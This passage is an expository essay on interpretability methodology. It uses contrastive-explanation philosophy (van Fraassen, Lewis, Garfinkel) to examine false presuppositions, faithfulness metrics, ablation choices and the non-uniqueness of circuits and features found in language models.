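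"Why does the model prefer the reference answer?" presupposes more than "How far does a replacement shift the gap between two logits?" Suppose that a model's logit for the reference answer, A, is 1 lower than its logit for a wrong answer, B, so the model prefers B. Head F adds 2 to the difference between A and B, head G subtracts 3, and nothing else affects it. Ablating F lowers the difference from −1 to −3, which makes F look like an important part of the reason why the model prefers A. The question's topic, that the model prefers A, is false, and its foil, that the model prefers B, is true, so two presuppositions fail at once. The corrective answer is that the model prefers B because of G and in spite of F.

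Faithfulness scores can hide a false presupposition. If the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −1 in the full model and −0.9 in a circuit, the circuit recovers 90% of the model's score. But both give the wrong answer a higher logit, so the circuit reproduces the model's error and can't explain a preference for the right answer.

Researchers can test the topic by checking the sign of the logit difference on each prompt before they patch anything. The average isn't enough, because logit differences of −1, −1, −1 and 7 average 1 even though the model prefers the foil on three of the four prompts. The corrective answer in this case is that the model favours the right answer on average but not on most prompts.

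### Facts that researchers can edit in almost any layer

Two outputs can't both be the model's first choice, but other foils can be true along with the topic. For example, the question "Which layer stores this fact?" presupposes that only one layer does, though several might.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to locate facts in language models. They then used the results to choose where to apply ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. This restriction amounts to checking that the why-question's topic was true.

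For each fact, they added noise to the subject's token vectors, restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then edited a layer to make the model give a false answer and computed

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit worked completely.

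ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These percentages make tracing look a little worse than it is. Edits succeeded almost completely in every layer but the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that layer, leaving little else for tracing to predict. But this near-uniform success undermines the original question. If someone asks why editing layer 6 changes the answer when editing layer 17 doesn't, the corrective answer is that editing layer 17 changes it too.

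"Stores" also conflates two different topics. Tracing concerns why the right answer becomes more probable on a noisy prompt, and editing concerns why the model gives a new answer after its weights are changed. Hase and colleagues tried to connect the two with a task called Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the right answer on the noisy prompt. In this task, tracing effects were related to edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted edit success much better.

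### A neuron that fits several descriptions

"What does this neuron mean?" presupposes that the neuron responds to one kind of text and not to others. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested this presupposition on BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took 624,712 sentences from four sources. For each neuron they studied in the final layer, they collected the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

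Neuron 221 seemed to have a different clear meaning in each of three datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, it was most active on those about what a song means. Among sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset, the top examples began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Among sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking out things like a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have been confident in the meaning found there.

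Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether the ten sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction here is a random weighted combination of all the neurons. Random sentences seldom produced the patterns, so the patterns weren't just imagined, but individual neurons were no more meaningful than random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

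Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, and sentences from each source of text occupy their own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, but they will be different sentences, with different similarities, in each source.

The top examples are not enough to show that neuron 221 means all three things, because each is only among the highest within its own source. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in just 38% of comparisons between two sources. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one source activated the neuron more than any top-ten sentence from the other. A safer corrective answer is that, among Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active on those about the meaning of songs. To say more, researchers need to compare activations across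 sources as well as examine the top sentences from each.

Many researchers have since turned from neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning. Asking what a feature means still presupposes that it has a single meaning, just as asking what a neuron means did.

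### A direction in a layer that does not carry the signal

A question can also have a true topic and false foils but no true answer of the kind requested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied what looks like such a case in the IOI circuit. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this layer.

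Makelov, Lange and Nanda nevertheless searched this layer for a direction that encodes the position. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They found a direction with a substantial effect.

A small network shows how this can happen. It copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden neurons:

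h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0, h₃ = *x*, output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero. If we run the network on 1, we can patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each neuron. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if we had patched h₃. The patch uses information from h₁, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, to change h₂, which can affect the output but is zero in every unpatched run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call h₂ a dormant pathway.

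They then checked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the table, a reduction of 100% would mean that the model preferred neither name, and a negative value means that the patch strengthened its preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
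| The same, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If MLP layer 8 carried the position, patching the whole layer should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction in it, but it didn't work at all. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov, Lange and Nanda even found a direction with a stronger effect in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The corrective answer is that a direction in the residual stream carries the position, and no direction in MLP layer 8 does.

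Patching the whole component is a good first test of this presupposition, but it isn't conclusive. A layer might contain two directions that both carry the position and cancel each other out, so patching the whole layer would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results would then imply that almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate contains such a pair.

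Their account may also explain why ROME works in so many layers. They found that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL is often close to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that had no role in recalling the fact.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

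Some of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the test for an illusion also rules out directions that everyone accepts. Their example is h₃ in the small network. They calculate that if we remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

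This calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than unit length, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues rescale the direction. In this network rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss worse. The activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when shortened and rescaled, because the part of it that remains points the same way. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it here, though not for the reason they give. The evidence from GPT-2 small is less vulnerable to this problem, since patching the whole layer is a separate test.

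Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the reduction in logit difference. An intervention that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour. They would count how often the answer flips, and they regard a rate of 4% as a failure to find anything. Their example is extreme, because GPT-2 small's logit difference on this task is about 3.5, and nearly halving it is a large change for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would reliably flip the answer.

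Yet the two groups hardly disagree about MLP layer 8. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the answer flipped as intended 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP layer. They concluded that the MLP activations carry almost no information about position. The remaining dispute is largely about the relevance relation. The direction in the MLP layer is a weak answer if we want to know what we could change to alter the output, but it is not an answer if we want to know what carried the position in an ordinary run.

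### The word "the" in "the mechanism"

A why-question presupposes at least one reason of the requested kind, while "What is the mechanism?" presupposes exactly one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this stronger presupposition on networks small enough to check every candidate.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

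The researchers searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To pass, a match had to predict the output perfectly when they replaced the neurons' activations with activations from other inputs. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

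As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

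Not all of these competing explanations are troubling. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. The circuit-first test also checks only whether a circuit can do the task alone, so circuits may pass even if the intact network doesn't rely on them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they held up under interventions on the network itself. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either. Nobody knows whether language models have this problem to the same degree, because their circuits can't be enumerated.

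One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues, citing van Fraassen, consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to be useful for purposes such as prediction and control. Two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention we care about serve those purposes equally well. This response works as long as we stay within the tests that both explanations have passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations can fit the observed data equally well and still diverge on new inputs, where a researcher who relies on one of them is guessing.

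A corrective answer to "What is the mechanism?" should therefore state that several explanations pass the test and describe what they have in common. This gives the equivalence class that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

### Random networks as a control

If a method returns an answer even when there is nothing to find, its answer is not evidence that the question has one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

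The counterpart for a neural network is to randomise its weights, which removes whatever it learned, and apply the same method. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared trained models with models at the start of training and with models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that even the input had no consistent structure.

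They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

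A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in randomised models but increased in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the features become more abstract. The description scores did not reflect this difference, so we shouldn't infer from them that the features of trained models are meaningless. Still, the corrective answer to "What has the model learned to represent here?" may be that the feature reflects the input text and not anything the model learned.

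Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary of directions at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. These constrained autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones.

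| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This control tests a narrower presupposition, that the directions an autoencoder learns are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues also tested this presupposition on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%.

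Circuit research needs a different control, because a fully randomised language model can't do IOI. For such a model, the question "Why does it prefer 'Mary'?" would have a false topic, and failing to find a circuit would show little about whether the method can detect a missing mechanism. A more informative control randomises one part of the model and keeps the behaviour, as Makelov and colleagues did with MLP layer 8. The model could still do the task without that layer's learned weights, so a method that credits the layer with carrying the position would do so whether or not the layer had learned anything.

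## Judging whether a circuit is a good answer

Van Fraassen judged an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the foils, and how it compares with other answers. Circuit researchers didn't design their tests around these criteria, so the match is loose. Faithfulness comes closest to measuring how far a circuit favours the topic. Completeness, minimality and formal hypothesis tests compare a circuit with rivals. Researchers have no settled way to estimate the probability that the model works as the circuit describes.

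### The faithfulness formula

Faithfulness, as Rai and colleagues calculated it, compares the scores *m* of the circuit C, the full model M and the fully ablated model ∅:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model, 2 in the circuit and −1 in the fully ablated model. Faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the fully ablated model scored 0 and the circuit still scored 2, faithfulness would be about 0.67. In practice, a different ablation would usually change the circuit's score too. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without subtracting the ablated model's score, which in effect assumes that score is 0.

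The baseline plays a similar role to van Fraassen's K(Q), the background against which we judge whether an answer favours the topic. He suggested that it should be compatible with every alternative. A baseline near 0 fits that suggestion better than one of −1, at which the ablated model already prefers "John". The choice of baseline can greatly affect a circuit's score. If the counterfactual prompts reverse the right answer, the baseline might be −3, and a circuit with no preference between the names would score (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5.

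A score above 1 means that the circuit outscores the full model, usually because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. If one component adds 4 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, the model scores 3. With a baseline of 0, a circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 4/3, and one with only the second has a faithfulness of −1/3 because it does worse than the fully ablated model.

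Measured faithfulness can be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, and 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in a Gemma model. As the researchers lowered the threshold and included more features, faithfulness moved towards 1, though not steadily.

Whether a faithfulness score above 1 is good depends on the topic of the why-question. A circuit with such a score strongly favours "Mary" over "John", but it doesn't explain why the model's preference is as large as it is. Researchers plot faithfulness at several circuit sizes and commonly summarise the curve with one of two areas. The area under the curve rewards scores above 1, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises them.

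### Whether the model uses the circuit

A circuit can be faithful even if the intact model doesn't use it. One example is the backup head B from earlier, which adds 2.5 to the logit difference only if the name mover head N, which adds 3, is inactive. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a second score, kill, which measures the effect of ablating the circuit itself. Kill is 1 if this has the same effect as ablating every candidate component.

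| Circuit | Logit difference with the rest ablated | Faithfulness | Logit difference with the circuit ablated | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.83 | 3 | 0 |
| N and B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B has a faithfulness of 0.83, but "because of what B does" is a false answer, since B does nothing on an ordinary run. Its kill score of 0 reflects this. N produces the whole preference, yet its kill score is only 0.17 because B takes over when N is removed. So neither score measures how probable an answer is.

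*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also ablates the circuit itself, but reports how much of the model's score remains. It calls this completeness, and the ideal value is 0. N's completeness is 0.83, which is 1 minus its kill score.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used "completeness" for a stricter test, the one that the IOI circuit failed. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, where either is enough to produce the answer. C₁ is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that names only C₁ leaves out half of what the model uses. The test is meant to exclude partial answers of this kind. For every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

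|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. F is the average logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit without K. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit but the model can still use C₂, so the score is large.

Nobody can check every subset, because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small incompleteness scores. They found the gap of 3.09 only when they built K one component at a time to make the score as large as possible. The resulting sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what most of them had in common.

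Minimality excludes the opposite kind of rival, a circuit padded with irrelevant components. Without it, the whole model would be the best answer, since it is perfectly faithful and complete. For every component *v* in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In the example with parallel circuits, removing one part of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ is still there. Researchers therefore take C₂ as K and remove it first, after which any missing part of C₁ breaks the behaviour. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's original logit difference. This test is lenient, because the researchers could choose a different K for each head and needed only one that worked. B would pass it too, with N as K.

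Van Fraassen preferred one answer to another only if the first screened off the second, and not the reverse. C₁ and C₂ screen each other off, because once we know that one is running, the other makes no difference to the output. He would therefore have no reason to choose between them. Wang and colleagues instead require an answer that includes both.

Wang and colleagues applied that requirement to choose between two actual circuits, their own of 26 heads and a "naïve" one of 13, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and some of the minor heads. The naïve circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away, so faithfulness alone would favour the smaller circuit. But tests with random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed large gaps between the naïve circuit and the model. When the researchers searched for the worst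 sets, both circuits did about equally badly, so the case for the larger circuit rests on the milder tests.

### Changing how researchers test the IOI circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the IOI circuit, varying one choice at a time.

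| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |

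A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether we average over prompts before or after calculating the ratio. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, and the baseline is 0. If we average the logit differences first, faithfulness is 2.25/2.5 = 0.9. If we calculate faithfulness for each prompt and then average, we get (0.75 + 1.5)/2 = 1.125. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

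Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be that large when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. For example, if the logit difference is 0.01 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 30,000%. Other prompts had scores well below 100%, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

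A circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball shows how the type of ablation affects the baseline. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, about what guessing would give. When activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport replaced the model's own, it was never right, because those activations pointed to the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% in this test. Its discoverers had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute their claim.

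Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that ablating components rather than connections made an even larger difference. A circuit's accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each of its components than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected.

### Shared circuits in models that write proofs

How researchers compare circuits also matters. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks each needed one proof rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q, and five tasks combined rules. The prompts had random names and irrelevant premises, but the rules stayed fixed, so changes in the task could not explain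 differences between circuits.

They extracted three kinds of circuit:

- a compact core that preserves the model's prediction
- a wider graph that also includes the components that feed information into and out of that core
- the smallest graph they tested that kept the model's loss below a set limit.

Sheng and Fu then asked whether an ordinary model shared a circuit with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, using prompts that both models got right. The average Jaccard index was 0.67, or roughly eight heads in common. But many of the 1,024 heads in each model had equal scores, and the procedure had chosen among tied heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. Groups of connections overlapped by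 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

Other results were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared circuit sizes under three training conditions and got the same ranking whether they treated the query and key sides of a head as one unit or two. Relaxing the strictest loss limit changed the ranking, but in the same way for both treatments.

They also ablated the components that appeared in a circuit for combined rules but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. These results are better evidence of what the components do than any measure of overlap between circuits.

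### Unreliable scores or different questions

This sensitivity may mean that faithfulness scores are unreliable, or that each setting scores an answer to a different question. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders favoured the second view. Their best evidence came from a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, which computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Patching in activations from another prompt leaves this information intact, while zero ablation destroys it. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit for zero ablation but not for patching.

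Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that three search algorithms perfectly recovered this network's true circuit for patching. The algorithms had seemed to miss part of the circuit because they used patching (or approximated it), while the "true" circuit they were originally compared with assumed zero ablation.

The tie-breaking result supports the first view. Nobody wants to know which heads two models share when equally important heads are listed in numerical order. That rule does not change the topic, the contrast class or the relevance relation, so the high overlap it produces is an artefact. The number of prompts in a mean ablation does not change the question either, since a small sample only gives a poorer estimate of the same average.

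Researchers could decide many of the less clear cases by collecting evidence. They could first repeat each test with the same settings and new prompts. If the scores vary as much within a setting as between settings, the difference between settings needs no further explanation. They could also predict which components each setting should add. For IOI, zero ablation should add components that make the model produce a name at all. If so, ablating those components should lower the combined probability of "Mary" and "John" but leave the logit difference between them about the same. If the extra components do something unrelated, or change from one run to the next, the second view fails this test.

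*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example of such a prediction. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Patching within a pair should therefore miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. The paper uses mean ablation, and argues that putting a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it. This makes a high score less likely to be luck, but doesn't rule luck out, because ablation can also remove components that oppose the right answer.

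The second view becomes an excuse when researchers use it only after a bad result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders ablated connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%. Their test matches the original claim best, so we can't set the result aside as the answer to some other question. Researchers who want to defend a circuit by the question it answers should name that question before they test the circuit and limit their claim to it.

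### Tests against rival circuits

A faithfulness of 0.87 means little unless we know how other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for this and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests set an ideal standard:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
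- **Independence:** after researchers ablate the circuit, the model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
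| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test can be too strict or too lenient. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored 2 above the model on half of the prompts and 2 below it on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal. They did not measure how often these tests miss a real departure.

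The IOI circuit failed this minimality test, although it had passed the one its discoverers designed. Shi and colleagues tested connections rather than heads, and they did not remove other parts of the circuit first, so a backup could easily look unnecessary. They could cut about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

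Both circuits did better when compared with random circuits. They were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and ablating either one did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. But when Shi and colleagues used activations from counterfactual prompts for the ablation, ablating either circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. They concluded that the damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

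Random circuits are also weak rivals, because nobody would propose one as an explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds a harder test by comparing a task's circuit with circuits for other tasks. For most of its six tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of each. But when the circuits were found with the search method EAP-IG, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks also overlapped more (an average Jaccard index of 0.56) than circuits the two methods found for the same task (0.23).

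Such a circuit may contain components that the model needs for almost any task, which would explain little about one task. The choice of metric may contribute to this result, because accuracy has every other token as a foil and so also depends on components that help the model produce a sensible word at all. Measuring the logit difference between two plausible answers might reveal more specific circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

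Another disadvantage of random rivals is that researchers select the candidate circuit, but not the rivals, for a high score. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable. A set of heads passes if its score is unusually high compared with the scores from those repetitions. The paper notes that passing doesn't show that the set is minimal or unique, so two sets could both pass and still be rival answers.

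## Whether the contrast belongs to the explanation or to the conversation

Researchers can defend a circuit by saying that its rivals answer other questions, but this defence assumes that the contrast is part of what a circuit explains. Philosophers disagree about that. Van Fraassen held that changing the contrast changes what is being explained, while David Lewis held that it only changes which causes are worth mentioning.

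### Two views of "rather than"

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly replied that that was where the money was. The asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this story in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) to argue, like van Fraassen, that explanations are relative to a set of alternatives. Their argument goes roughly like this:

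1. People can ask the same why-question, word for word, with different foils in mind.
2. A true reply can be a good answer with one foil and a bad answer with another.
3. If the reply explained the topic by itself, it would do so whatever the foil.
4. So a reply explains the topic only in contrast to particular foils.

Lipton supports the second premise with the example of a race. An explanation of why Johnson rather than Christie won may not explain why Johnson rather than Williams won. If Christie was injured and Williams was healthy, Johnson's good health helps explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams.

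Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), starts from causes instead of questions:

1. Every event has a long, branching causal history, which is the same whoever asks about it.
2. To explain the event is to give some information about that history.
3. Nobody could give all of it, so every explainer has to choose.
4. A "rather than" guides the choice. It asks the explainer to leave out whatever would also have belonged to the foil's causal history if the foil had happened.
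5. So the foil helps to select information about the causal history but doesn't change the history.

Lewis once flew to Brisbane because he had too little time to take the train. His reasons for wanting to be in Brisbane also caused the flight. But they would equally have caused a train journey, so they don't explain why he flew rather than took the train.

Lewis can agree that Sutton gave a bad answer and still reject the third premise of Garfinkel and van Fraassen's argument. Sutton gave true information about why he robbed banks, but it wasn't the information the asker wanted. This is one of seven faults Lewis lists. Others include telling people what they already know, giving them more than they can handle and failing to correct a mistaken belief. Someone describing Melbourne's trains and trams could commit the same faults, so Lewis concludes that there is "no special subject: pragmatics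 of explanation".

Lewis's rule for "rather than" may be too permissive. In the earlier example, he visited Monash University rather than Oxford. If both had invited him, Monash's invitation would fail Lipton's difference condition but pass Lewis's test, because Monash's invitation wouldn't have helped to cause a visit to Oxford. Something similar could happen in a network where one head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and another adds 2 to the logit for "John". Ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by 2, so researchers would credit that head, as they would under Lewis's rule, even though the two heads together don't change the logit difference.

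Lewis is stricter than van Fraassen about chance events. He thinks we can explain why a chance event happened, because it has causes, but never why it happened rather than its alternative, because the alternative would have had the same causal history. Suppose GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, and a program picks "Mary" at random from this distribution. Van Fraassen could say that the IOI heads explain why it picked "Mary" rather than "John", because they greatly raised the odds. Lewis can't say this if the pick really is a matter of chance, however high the odds. Most circuit questions avoid the problem because they are about logits, which the model computes deterministically.

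John Worrall objected to van Fraassen on different grounds, arguing that contrast contributes nothing to scientific explanation. Explanations that imply their topic seem to support him. If a physicist deduces that a planet's orbit is an ellipse, the deduction also rules out every other shape, so naming one of them as the foil adds nothing. A complete trace of GPT-2 small's computation would rule out every foil in the same way. But circuit researchers report only selected parts of that trace, and those parts may favour the model's output over only some foils. Component A in the earlier toy network, for example, favours "Mary" over words that aren't names but not over "John".

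### A model built on conversation

Lewis left the choice of what to mention to the ordinary standards of conversation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, make those standards precise. They assume that "because" reports a cause and that speakers try to be useful. Their model has five steps:

1. A listener considers several ways the causes might be arranged and gives each a probability.
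2. A speaker who knows the true arrangement says that a fact holds because of X. The listener rules out every arrangement in which X didn't cause the fact.
3. The listener chooses an action, whose reward depends on the true arrangement.
4. The speaker picks the message that leads to the highest reward, minus the cost of producing and processing it.
5. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose this message and not another.

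The value of an explanation *m* is the reward it adds:

Goodness(*m*) = Σ π(*a* | *m*) R(*a*) − Σ π(*a*) R(*a*),

where both sums run over the possible actions. R(*a*) is the reward for action *a* in the actual situation, π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener chooses *a* after hearing *m*, and π(*a*) is the probability without an explanation.

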